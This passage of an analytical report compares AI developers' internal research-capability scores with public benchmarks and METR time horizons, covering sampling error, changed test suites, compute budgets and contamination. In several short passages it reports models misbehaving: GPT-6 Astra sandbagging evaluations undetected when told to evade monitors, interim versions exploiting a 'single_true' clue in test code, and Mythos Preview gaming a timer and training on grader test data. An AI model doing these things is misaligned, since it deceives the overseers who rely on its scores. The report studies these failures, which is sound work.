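With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and reducing it to five takes about 740 tasks. Both models attempted the same tasks and probably failed many of the same ones, which makes the comparison more precise. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 370 tasks would be enough for a five-point margin. If the suite is smaller than that, o3's lead is within the range of chance.

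PaperBench has 20 papers, and a model earns partial credit on each, so the margin of error depends on how much the gap between the two models varies from paper to paper. If that gap has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin on the average is about 7 points, slightly more than o4-mini's six-point lead. With only 10 papers, as in the later cards, the margin would be about 11 points. GPT-5.2's one-point deficit on those 10 papers is therefore no evidence that it was worse at reproducing research.

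An outside measurement slightly supports the internal ranking. According to OpenAI's summary, METR estimated time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini, but it tested earlier versions of both models, and the two figures are close. OpenAI reports that METR later estimated 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. An interval that wide would cover both earlier estimates.

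OpenAI publishes confidence intervals for some of its scores. For GPT-5.2, it calculated them by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same problems. OpenAI warns that this method mostly ignores how much problems differ from one another, so the intervals can be too tight on very small sets. OPQA is an extreme case, with only 20 problems, and its score of 8% is equivalent to 1.6 of them.

Suppose a model always solved one of the 20 problems, solved another in six out of ten attempts and never solved the rest. Its score would be 8%. Resampling the attempts would give an interval of roughly 6.5% to 9.5%, because only one problem's result varies between attempts. But if OpenAI had picked 20 other problems of the same kind, the score could easily have been anywhere between 0% and about 20%. OpenAI wants to know whether the model can diagnose its research problems in general, so the wider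 range is the relevant one, while the narrow interval shows how much the score would vary if the model repeated this test.

### Different conditions under one heading

Scores within a single card can also come from different model versions and settings. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 reached 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported problems in open-source software. That score came from a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The scores on OpenAI PRs and PaperBench came from launch candidates with normal safety training. Refusals are probably rare in ordinary coding, so this difference may have little effect on the scores.

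OpenAI ran 477 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and averaged four tries at each. For models before o3-mini, it had used another scaffold, Agentless, which allowed up to five tries to produce a usable code change and left the unusable ones out of the average. The change in scores from o1 to o3 on this benchmark therefore reflects both better models and a new scaffold. On SWE-Lancer, each model had only one attempt at each task, and OpenAI warned that results could vary considerably between runs.

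The internal suite also had a scaffold problem. OpenAI suspected that o3-mini did badly on OpenAI's pull requests because the model followed instructions poorly and confused the format for calling tools. If so, part of the improvement from o3-mini to o3 came from learning to use the test software. That improvement is useful to anyone who wants an agent to write code, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model could do research.

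OpenAI turned off web browsing for both its internal OpenAI PRs test and PaperBench. Browsing might have leaked the company's code onto the internet during the internal test, and it could have let the model look up information about the published papers in PaperBench. In this respect, OpenAI's PaperBench run is closer to the internal test than an outsider's rerun with browsing would be.

For MLE-bench, the time limit and the number of attempts can vary too. OpenAI normally gave an agent 24 hours for a contest but allowed up to 100 hours in some experiments. It reports either the share of single attempts that won a medal or the share of contests in which at least one of several attempts did. If an agent wins a medal in 10% of attempts at every contest, and its attempts are independent, five attempts per contest would produce at least one medal 41% of the time, so the two kinds of score are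 not directly comparable.

### Two internal tests with very different answers

OPQA and the debugging suite both involve finding out why OpenAI's research or engineering went wrong. In the GPT-5.5 card, the best score was 50.5% on the debugging suite and 5.8% on OPQA. An outsider who saw only the debugging score would think the models were much better at this work than one who saw only the OPQA score.

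The unsolvable problems in OPQA lowered its scores, but they can explain only part of the difference. A score of 5.8% is about 1.2 of the 20 problems. If the model had solved half of the solvable problems, 17 or 18 of the 20 must have been unsolvable. OpenAI refers to "some problems", which suggests fewer than that. If five were unsolvable, for example, the corrected score would still be under 8%.

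The difficulty of the tasks probably accounts for more of the difference. Each OPQA problem had taken a team over a day, whereas the bugs in the debugging suite had taken experienced researchers from hours to days. Grading may also matter. In OpenAI's analysis of how success on the debugging suite changes with task length, a model passed if it gave any help that would have unblocked the researcher, including a partial explanation of the cause. Even by this generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the bugs that OpenAI estimated had taken longest to fix, though OpenAI calls these estimates very rough.

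Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similarly split, with the model beating the expert-level threshold on the LLM training task but falling short of the cutoff on the broader suite 2. An outsider comparing internal scores with public ones has to choose which internal score to use, and that choice alone can determine whether they agree.

### Reduced, replaced and dropped tests

No internal or public test in the table keeps the same form from the first card to the last. These are the main changes, with the reasons OpenAI gives alongside the results.

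| Change | First card with the change | Reason or method |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer cut to its coding tasks | GPT-5 | None given |
| MLE-bench cut from 75 contests to 30 | GPT-5 | OpenAI picked interesting and diverse contests that need under 50 GB and under 10 hours |
| PaperBench cut from 20 papers to 10 | GPT-5 | OpenAI kept papers with under 10 GB of outside data |
| Interview questions absent | GPT-5.2, or earlier | In April 2025, OpenAI had called the coding problems saturated |
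| SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer absent | GPT-5.2, or earlier | None given |
| PaperBench absent | GPT-5.5, or earlier | None given |
| Monorepo-Bench in place of OpenAI PRs | GPT-5.5, or earlier | None given |
| Monorepo-Bench dropped | GPT-5.6 | Scores were nearing saturation |
| OPQA dropped | GPT-5.6 | Some problems were unsolvable, which made results hard to interpret |
| MLE-Bench Revised in place of MLE-bench | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI replaced contests that were saturated or told it little |

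The smaller version of MLE-bench shows how a subset can mislead. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported a best score of 9%, from ChatGPT agent, on a selection of 30 contests. In the original 2024 study, Chan and colleagues reported 8.7% for GPT-4o in its best scaffold, on all 75 contests. The two models also ran with different software around them. A harder selection or setup is a more likely explanation for the similar scores than a lack of progress over almost a year. The smaller number of contests also makes the newer score less precise, because 9% of 30 is fewer than three medals.

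The change from OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the procedure for both in almost the same words. The new name could mean a new set of tasks or a larger version of the old one. Until OpenAI explains how the two are related, a rise from o3's 44% on OpenAI PRs to a later score on Monorepo-Bench does not measure progress.

Replacing easy tests with harder ones is reasonable, but it makes comparing scores over time misleading. The leading internal scores in the table include 44% in April 2025 and 50.5% in April 2026. These come from different tests, so the small increase doesn't show that progress was slow. If a developer keeps retiring test suites as models approach the maximum score, scores on its current suite will always be well below the maximum, however capable the models have become.

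The changes have also left outsiders with less to compare. OpenAI used four public benchmarks in its self-improvement tests for GPT-5 (SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer), two for GPT-5.2 and only MLE-bench for GPT-5.5. PaperBench was the closest of the four to research, and models' last scores on it show no sign of mastery. Scores on the replacement, MLE-Bench Revised, are harder to reproduce, because outsiders would need OpenAI's machine-made reference solutions as well as the public contests. OpenAI also says the revised version is more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

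When OpenAI introduced the new suite with GPT-5.6, it also ran older models on it, which helps with continuity. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra beat GPT-5.5 on the debugging suite, NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite. Comparisons like these, within one card, are the safest in the series, but OpenAI cautions in several cards that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

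Some inconsistencies are editing mistakes. In the summary of the self-improvement results in one published version of the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI rules out the High level for "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model, instead of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had evidently reused the earlier text. The results below the summary are for GPT-5.5, so the mistake does not invalidate them, but it makes it harder to tell how closely OpenAI had considered the conclusion for the new model.

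### From 50.5% to 78.05%

The debugging suite is the only internal test with exact scores from both before and after the July 2026 change. The best score rose from 50.5% for GPT-5.5 in April to 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The suite also has the same 41 bugs in both cards, so this rise is the best evidence in the series of a large internal gain.

OpenAI may have changed how it calculates the score. The September score of 78.05% equals 32 of 41 bugs, but the April score of 50.5%, which OpenAI calls a median, equals about 20.7 bugs. The April score therefore probably includes partial credit or averages several attempts at each bug, and the September score may not. If OpenAI counted a partly correct diagnosis as half a success in April and as a full success in September, that change would account for some of the rise.

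If the scoring did stay the same, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 27.5 percentage points. Counting each bug as a pass or a fail gives a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so the gain could be as small as 8 points or as large as 47. The true range is probably narrower, because both models worked on the same bugs.

An outsider can then ask whether a gain of this size fits the public trend, using the logistic formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The steps are:

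- Convert each score s into ln(s / (1 − s)). This gives 0.02 for 50.5% and 1.27 for 78.05%, a difference of 1.25.
- Divide by the suite's slope. If the slope is 0.1, the gain is equivalent to about 12 points on the public index.
- Compare this with the public trend. At about 15 points a year, the best models should gain between five and six points in the four and a half months between the two releases.

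On these assumptions, the internal score rose about twice as fast as the public trend would predict. But given the sampling error on the two scores, the gain could be equivalent to anywhere from about 3 to 22 index points, a range that includes the 5 or 6 predicted by the trend. The slope is also a guess. If it were 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, the central estimate would drop to about 6 points and match the trend almost exactly. The internal jump is therefore compatible with steady progress on public benchmarks or with progress several times faster.

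OpenAI could narrow this range considerably by publishing debugging scores for five or six models under the same scoring rule, along with the number of attempts. Outsiders could then estimate the slope instead of assuming it.

### Scores just below a threshold

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% (32 of 41 bugs) is below its indicative threshold for the High level of self-improvement. That claim is weak without the size of the margin, because the 95% range for a score of 32 out of 41 is about 63% to 88%. If the threshold is 80% or 85%, the model might well have passed it on another set of 41 bugs. If it is 95%, the result is much more secure.

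Readers could also disagree about what a saturated suite means. In April 2025, OpenAI described its pull-request tasks as measuring progress towards automating the work of its research engineers. It later retired the similar Monorepo-Bench because scores were approaching the ceiling. A critic could say that OpenAI set a test for a dangerous ability and dropped it when its models were about to pass.

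OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since even a perfect score on the pull-request tasks would not show that a model can decide what to change. In the April 2025 card, OpenAI had already described well-specified coding tasks as much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. It makes similar points about the newer tests, noting for instance that good results on NanoGPT come from a small training setup and do not show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model. The defence would be more convincing if OpenAI said in advance which scores on which tests would count as High, because otherwise it can explain away each new suite once models master it.

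A low score is also weaker evidence of low ability if the model could have scored higher. On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that models often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and that more reasoning effort could lower their scores because they optimised too narrowly against the evaluation.

Deliberate underperformance is a more serious concern. In adversarial tests where OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to hold back on evaluations without being detected. This is not evidence that it held back on the debugging suite, but it weakens one reason to trust a low score, which is that the developer would notice if the model were deliberately underperforming.

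### Testing the same skill in public and in private

Agreement between the internal and public scores would show that OpenAI's reporting is consistent, but not that the internal scores are correct. OpenAI also runs the public benchmarks, chooses the subsets and sets up the scaffolds, so a mistake in how it runs agents could lower both sets of scores. Outsiders also can't check from a system card whether the model really found the cause of 32 bugs.

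Some faults are visible only to people who can read the records of individual runs. One of OpenAI's private biology tests asked models to pick the protein designs that would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one design in each set of five would. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim versions of GPT-6 Astra had worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". That clue could have raised scores, whereas the unsolvable problems in OPQA lowered them, and neither fault was apparent from the published score.

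OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for the same model include a better way to compare public and private results. ExploitBench is a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control.

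OpenAI therefore built an internal version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Both versions test the same skill in the same format, so a lower score on the internal one would point to contamination of the public one, if the new flaws are equally difficult. GPT-6 Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the internal version, so remembering old flaws does not fully explain its lead.

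None of the internal research tests in these cards has such a close public counterpart. Debugging an OpenAI experiment and winning a Kaggle contest differ in skill, materials and grading, so a gap between a model's scores on the two has too many possible explanations. A public set of research bugs, drawn from open-source projects and graded by the same rules as OpenAI's 41, would rule out several of those explanations.

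## What independent re-runs find

When someone other than the developer runs a public benchmark, a fault in the developer's test software can't distort both the internal and public scores. But *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which analyses 34 models, notes that developers report most scores for frontier models themselves and that independent checks come weeks to months after a release.

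### The four research benchmarks in outside hands

Outsiders run PaperBench and MLE-bench, but usually to compare scaffolds, and they rarely match OpenAI's conditions. For example, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) used the official procedure to test scaffolds, including the two that Starace and colleagues had tried, on all 20 PaperBench papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. According to the paper, a full evaluation cost about $832, which limited how often the test could be repeated. OpenAI had stopped reporting PaperBench by the GPT-5.5 card, so there is no recent OpenAI score to compare with the outside scores. The grader is also newer than the one that Starace and colleagues checked against human grading, and it may be stricter or more lenient.

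The same team used MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench, to compare several automated engineering systems. It also ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, using the team's own setup. It treated official leaderboard scores as context only, because other teams had produced them under other conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 30 contests it had selected itself, so the choice of contests alone could explain a difference between the two results. The team reports averages over three runs with their standard error. With three runs, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either way, so modest differences between systems may be due to chance.

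METR runs the RE-Bench tasks itself, but as part of the larger suite it uses to estimate time horizons. Those results give one figure for the whole suite, not a separate RE-Bench score to compare with a developer's. The seven RE-Bench tasks take people at least eight hours each, and METR's time-horizon estimates for the best models passed eight hours in early 2026, so RE-Bench is becoming less able to distinguish the leading models. MLE-bench has the same problem, and OpenAI replaced some of its contests for that reason. Models still had room to improve on PaperBench when OpenAI last reported scores.

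SWE-Lancer is the hardest of the four to use as a check on current models, because OpenAI last reported it for GPT-5. An outsider who ran it on a 2026 model would learn something about that model's software engineering but would have no OpenAI figure to compare the result with.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. On April 18, 2025, after OpenAI released the model, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for it.

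The two tests differed in at least three ways. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's explanation that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or different problems. The benchmark had 180 problems in its November 2024 version and 290 in the February 2025 version that Epoch AI used. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, described the public version as "a different model tuned for chat/product use". It added that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

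Chance can't account for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. If OpenAI scored 25% on 180 problems and Epoch AI scored 10% on 290, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

The change of problems can explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on the first set of 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set includes all 180, solving those 45 and none of the added problems would still give a score of 15.5%. Even in that case, the change of problems would account for less than two-thirds of the gap.

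Computing power is the most likely main cause of the gap. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the score of over 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. If both of OpenAI's scores came from the same model and problems, the computing budget alone could produce a gap of this size. The change of model would then explain little of the gap, though the effects of a weaker model and a better scaffold could also have cancelled out. Running the released o3 on the original 180 problems with the December budget would have helped to separate these causes.

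According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch AI can test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so a third group could not simply repeat the test. A matching score from Epoch AI would not have ruled out tuning, because a model trained on the problems would do well whoever ran the test. Comparing the model's scores on the holdout problems and on the others would be a better check.

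### One name, two models

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI ran them on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) notes that the newer version was the first model to complete both ranges from start to finish, so the earlier version had not completed both. A reader who saw only the name "Mythos Preview" could have taken either result as the model's ability.

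METR's public list labels its entry "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so METR's time horizon for Mythos and AISI's later cyber result may come from two different models. The same mismatch could occur with an internal score from a system card, and those scores often have no label to show outsiders which version was tested.

### How much compute and extra attempts change a score

McFadyen's team at AISI also measured how much test conditions alone can change a score. Using the same scaffold throughout, the team ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It added data from two earlier sets of cybersecurity tests.

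Three changes gave the models more room to work:

- The team raised the limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, the limit went from the usual 1 million per attempt to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, it went from 64,000 to 5 million.
- When the text of an attempt grew too long for the model to handle, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on.
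- A model could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one condition, the software told it whether each answer was right. In the other, it learned only that the software had saved the answer.

Raising budgets well past the usual limits increased scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, where models work through a command line, but gains were weaker on some other tests. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, where models could use it to rule out a wrong answer and keep searching. Such feedback is rarely available in research, so a score that depends on it is weaker evidence of how well a model works unaided.

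Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. This is the most important result for comparing internal and public scores, because a small fixed budget can understate newer models by more than older ones. Suppose a large budget adds 5 points to an old model's score and 15 to a new one's. A developer that always uses large budgets would then report 10 points more progress than outsiders who always use small ones. Fitting a curve to earlier models' scores would not correct for this, because the error grows from one model to the next.

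The experiment is a limited guide to AI research tests. It includes none of the four research benchmarks, and its FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so each one is worth about 8 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. They deliberately chose simple methods, so a developer that adapts its scaffold to each test could gain more than they did.

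### What size of gap is ordinary

In the original PaperBench study, changing the scaffold moved o1's score by 11 percentage points, close to the 15-point disagreement over o3. There is less evidence on contamination, because the test with rewritten MLE-bench contests covered only one model, from 2024.

Differences between benchmarks add to the uncertainty. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* fits a straight line to the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions:

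GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

The correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA scores is 0.72, close to Epoch AI's typical figure for a pair of benchmarks. But the 95% prediction interval for a single model's score is plus or minus 16 percentage points. A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified should score about 87% on GPQA, with a range from 71% to above 100%. Since scores can't exceed 100%, a straight line predicts poorly near the top of the scale, and a logistic curve would do better.

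Part of that spread comes from differences between companies. Google's models scored 5.5 points higher on the science test than their coding scores predicted, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points lower. But these differences can change. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the team had set its prediction line, scored 2.9 points above it. An outsider who had corrected for Anthropic's usual shortfall would have predicted a score nearly 10 points too low.

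As a rough rule, an internal score can differ by up to about 15 percentage points from the score predicted from one public benchmark without needing special explanation, because differences in scaffold, budget or choice of tasks could each produce most of that gap. The rule applies to scores in the middle of the scale, since 15 points matter far more when the expected score is 5%. Outsiders can allow a smaller gap if they predict from many benchmarks at once, or if the developer publishes its scaffold, token limit and number of attempts.

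### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most sustained outside measurement of abilities close to AI research. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, METR first pays skilled people to do its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log h − log t)))

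Here t is the time people need for the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon. The formula has the same form as the one used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, but METR measures difficulty by how long people take instead of estimating it from the models' scores.

Most of the tasks in the suite METR used until late 2026 involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score all of them. A full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. Programs and reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated, and METR also checks whether the token limit was too low. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run alone. Models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

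By spring 2026 the suite was too easy. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results did little to set an upper limit on its horizon. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The times for long tasks were also less certain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR more often had to estimate them because it lacked measurements. METR warned on its site that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

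Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take enough time off work to do it.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. It reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table lists this result alongside earlier estimates.

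| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 71 hours (13 to 11,400), which METR did not treat as robust |
| Leading public models, on the new tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

The 71-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a suite with too few long tasks, and 27 hours falls well inside its interval. The drop from 71 to 27 hours therefore does not mean that models got worse.

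Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first estimate, which used models released up to March 2025. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings, or about 17 months at the new rate. The update appeared 20 months after March 2025, which is roughly consistent because the leading models came out before METR published its results.

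The public index shows a similar rate of progress. It rises 15 points a year, and about five points correspond to each doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling every four months. Internal results that show this rate are consistent with two public measures, but a developer that reports a doubling every month would have to explain why its tests show much faster progress.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

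On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. Results are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

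Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Meeting METR's bar evidently doesn't require producing something its staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so outsiders have no doubling time for judgement to compare with the one for software.

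Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has found a similar difference internally, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. An internal figure can therefore be lower than a public one without either being wrong. People disagree about what this gap means, but one would expect lower scores on real tasks if real research requires more judgement and comes with less explicit instructions.

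In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot directly measured help with one well-defined task, scored by the script's running time, but it does not show how much faster a whole research project would go.

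### Do the human times hold up?

The time horizon depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and critics have focused on those times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR had only about three successful attempts per task in its main set of software tasks, mostly by people from its staff's professional networks. METR also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it offered bonuses for speed. METR found that the regular maintainers of its own code were 5 to 18 times faster than such contractors. It acknowledges that people who know a project well would need less time, and suggests treating its figures as the time a new hire or freelancer would take.

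Errors in the human times would change the horizons, but they would change the doubling time only if they were proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others. If experts were five times faster on every task, a rise from 1 hour to 27 would become a rise from 12 minutes to 5.4 hours, which is still 4.75 doublings. If experts were no faster on one-hour tasks but five times faster on 27-hour ones, the rise would be from 1 hour to 5.4, and the doubling time would be about 7 months instead of 3.6. Witkin suspects that the error does vary with task length, because expertise may save more time on long tasks.

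A reanalysis of METR's data supports the trend more than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had averaged only people's successful attempts, and counting the failed ones as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, the opposite direction from Witkin's complaint. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could change.

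METR also assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without this assumption. For tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to how hard the AI systems found them. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship was close to METR's assumption. The leading models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so this flat stretch is unlikely to account for their rapid gains since then.

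METR's own earlier revision also left the results broadly intact. It re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 with a larger task suite and different test software, and most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Those intervals were wide, so this is only a modest test of the original estimates.

Contamination remains a weak point. Witkin notes that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of METR's original suite, have public solutions. This figure doesn't measure how much models gained from any solutions they saw. Comparing scores on these tasks with scores on private tasks of the same length would give a better estimate of that gain.

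### Released and unreleased models

Outsiders usually test models after release, but a developer's internal claims may be about a model that nobody else can use. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate, and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some models, and its site listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon.

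At METR's current doubling time, an internal model two months ahead of the company's public one would have a time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and a model four months ahead would have one just over twice as long. An internal result that far above the public record would therefore not contradict it. An outsider could check the internal result if the developer said which version produced it and then released that version. Checking it sooner requires access to the unreleased model or to the company's records, as METR has had at Anthropic.

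## Private and public capability indices compared

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but released it only to selected partners, so most outsiders could not run it on public benchmarks. In the system card, Anthropic reported the model's score on AECI, its private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on that index had suddenly become much faster. Within weeks, outsiders converted the score to the public scale and found the model roughly on the industry's trend. The results differ mostly because each side compared the model with a different trend line.

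### The bend in Anthropic's index

AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic, according to an entry on Epoch AI in online notes about the system card. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same notes, adds that Mythos Preview's score is less certain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it, and that the result depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

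Anthropic measured the bend using two break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. Mythos Preview is the only model after the second break, so the higher ratio depends entirely on its score.

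Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and updated the analysis in that model's system card. It fitted a straight line, rising 13.6 points a year, to the scores of eight leading Claude models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic considered within the normal error.

The old trend fell from 15.7 points a year in the earlier card to 13.6 in the later one, although both figures cover the period up to Opus 4.6. On the newer figures, a line from the trend at Opus 4.6's release to Mythos Preview would rise by about 48 points a year, a ratio of about 3.6 to the old trend. So refitting the index, or changing which models define the line, was enough to lower the ratio from 4.28.

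Anthropic also ran the model on its research suite 1. *Section 2*, another summary from the same notes, gives these results:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speed-up | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Time series forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| LLM training, average speed-up | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Quadruped reinforcement learning, best score | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
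| Novel compiler, tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

Three of the five results got slightly or clearly worse from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while all five improved with Mythos Preview. That fits a large jump with Mythos Preview, except in LLM training, where the speed-up doubled with Opus 4.6 and then grew by only about half. Two of the results come from the best run only, which makes them less reliable. Anthropic left out runs in which Mythos Preview had cheated. In one, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

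### Converting the score to the public scale

Opus 4.6 had about 152.5 points on Anthropic's index and 155.2 on Epoch AI's at the time. To convert between the two scales, an analyst takes the models that have both scores and fits a straight line:

ECI = p + q × AECI

The analyst then puts Mythos Preview's AECI score into the formula. *How good is Mythos?* did this and also made two estimates without AECI, by running Epoch AI's published code on the public benchmark scores in Anthropic's system card.

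| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line conversion from AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |
| Epoch AI's code, with benchmarks that Epoch AI includes and Anthropic reported | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| The same code, with SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified and a few more benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |

The technology writer Ramez Naam published a chart of a similar conversion, which also gave about 161. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd passed on a warning that this figure was probably slightly too high because Anthropic had scaled its index incorrectly. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points, but Anthropic had set the October version to 130.

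The effect of this error depends on what else Anthropic held fixed. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the October version scores 134.3. If Anthropic had only shifted the whole scale so that this model scored 130, every AECI score would be about 4.3 points too low. But if it had also kept GPT-5 at 150, it would have stretched a true gap of 15.7 points to 20, an increase of 27%, and models above GPT-5 would score too high. For example, a model with a true score of 158 would get about 160. The stretched scale better fits Todd's description of Anthropic's numbers as too high.

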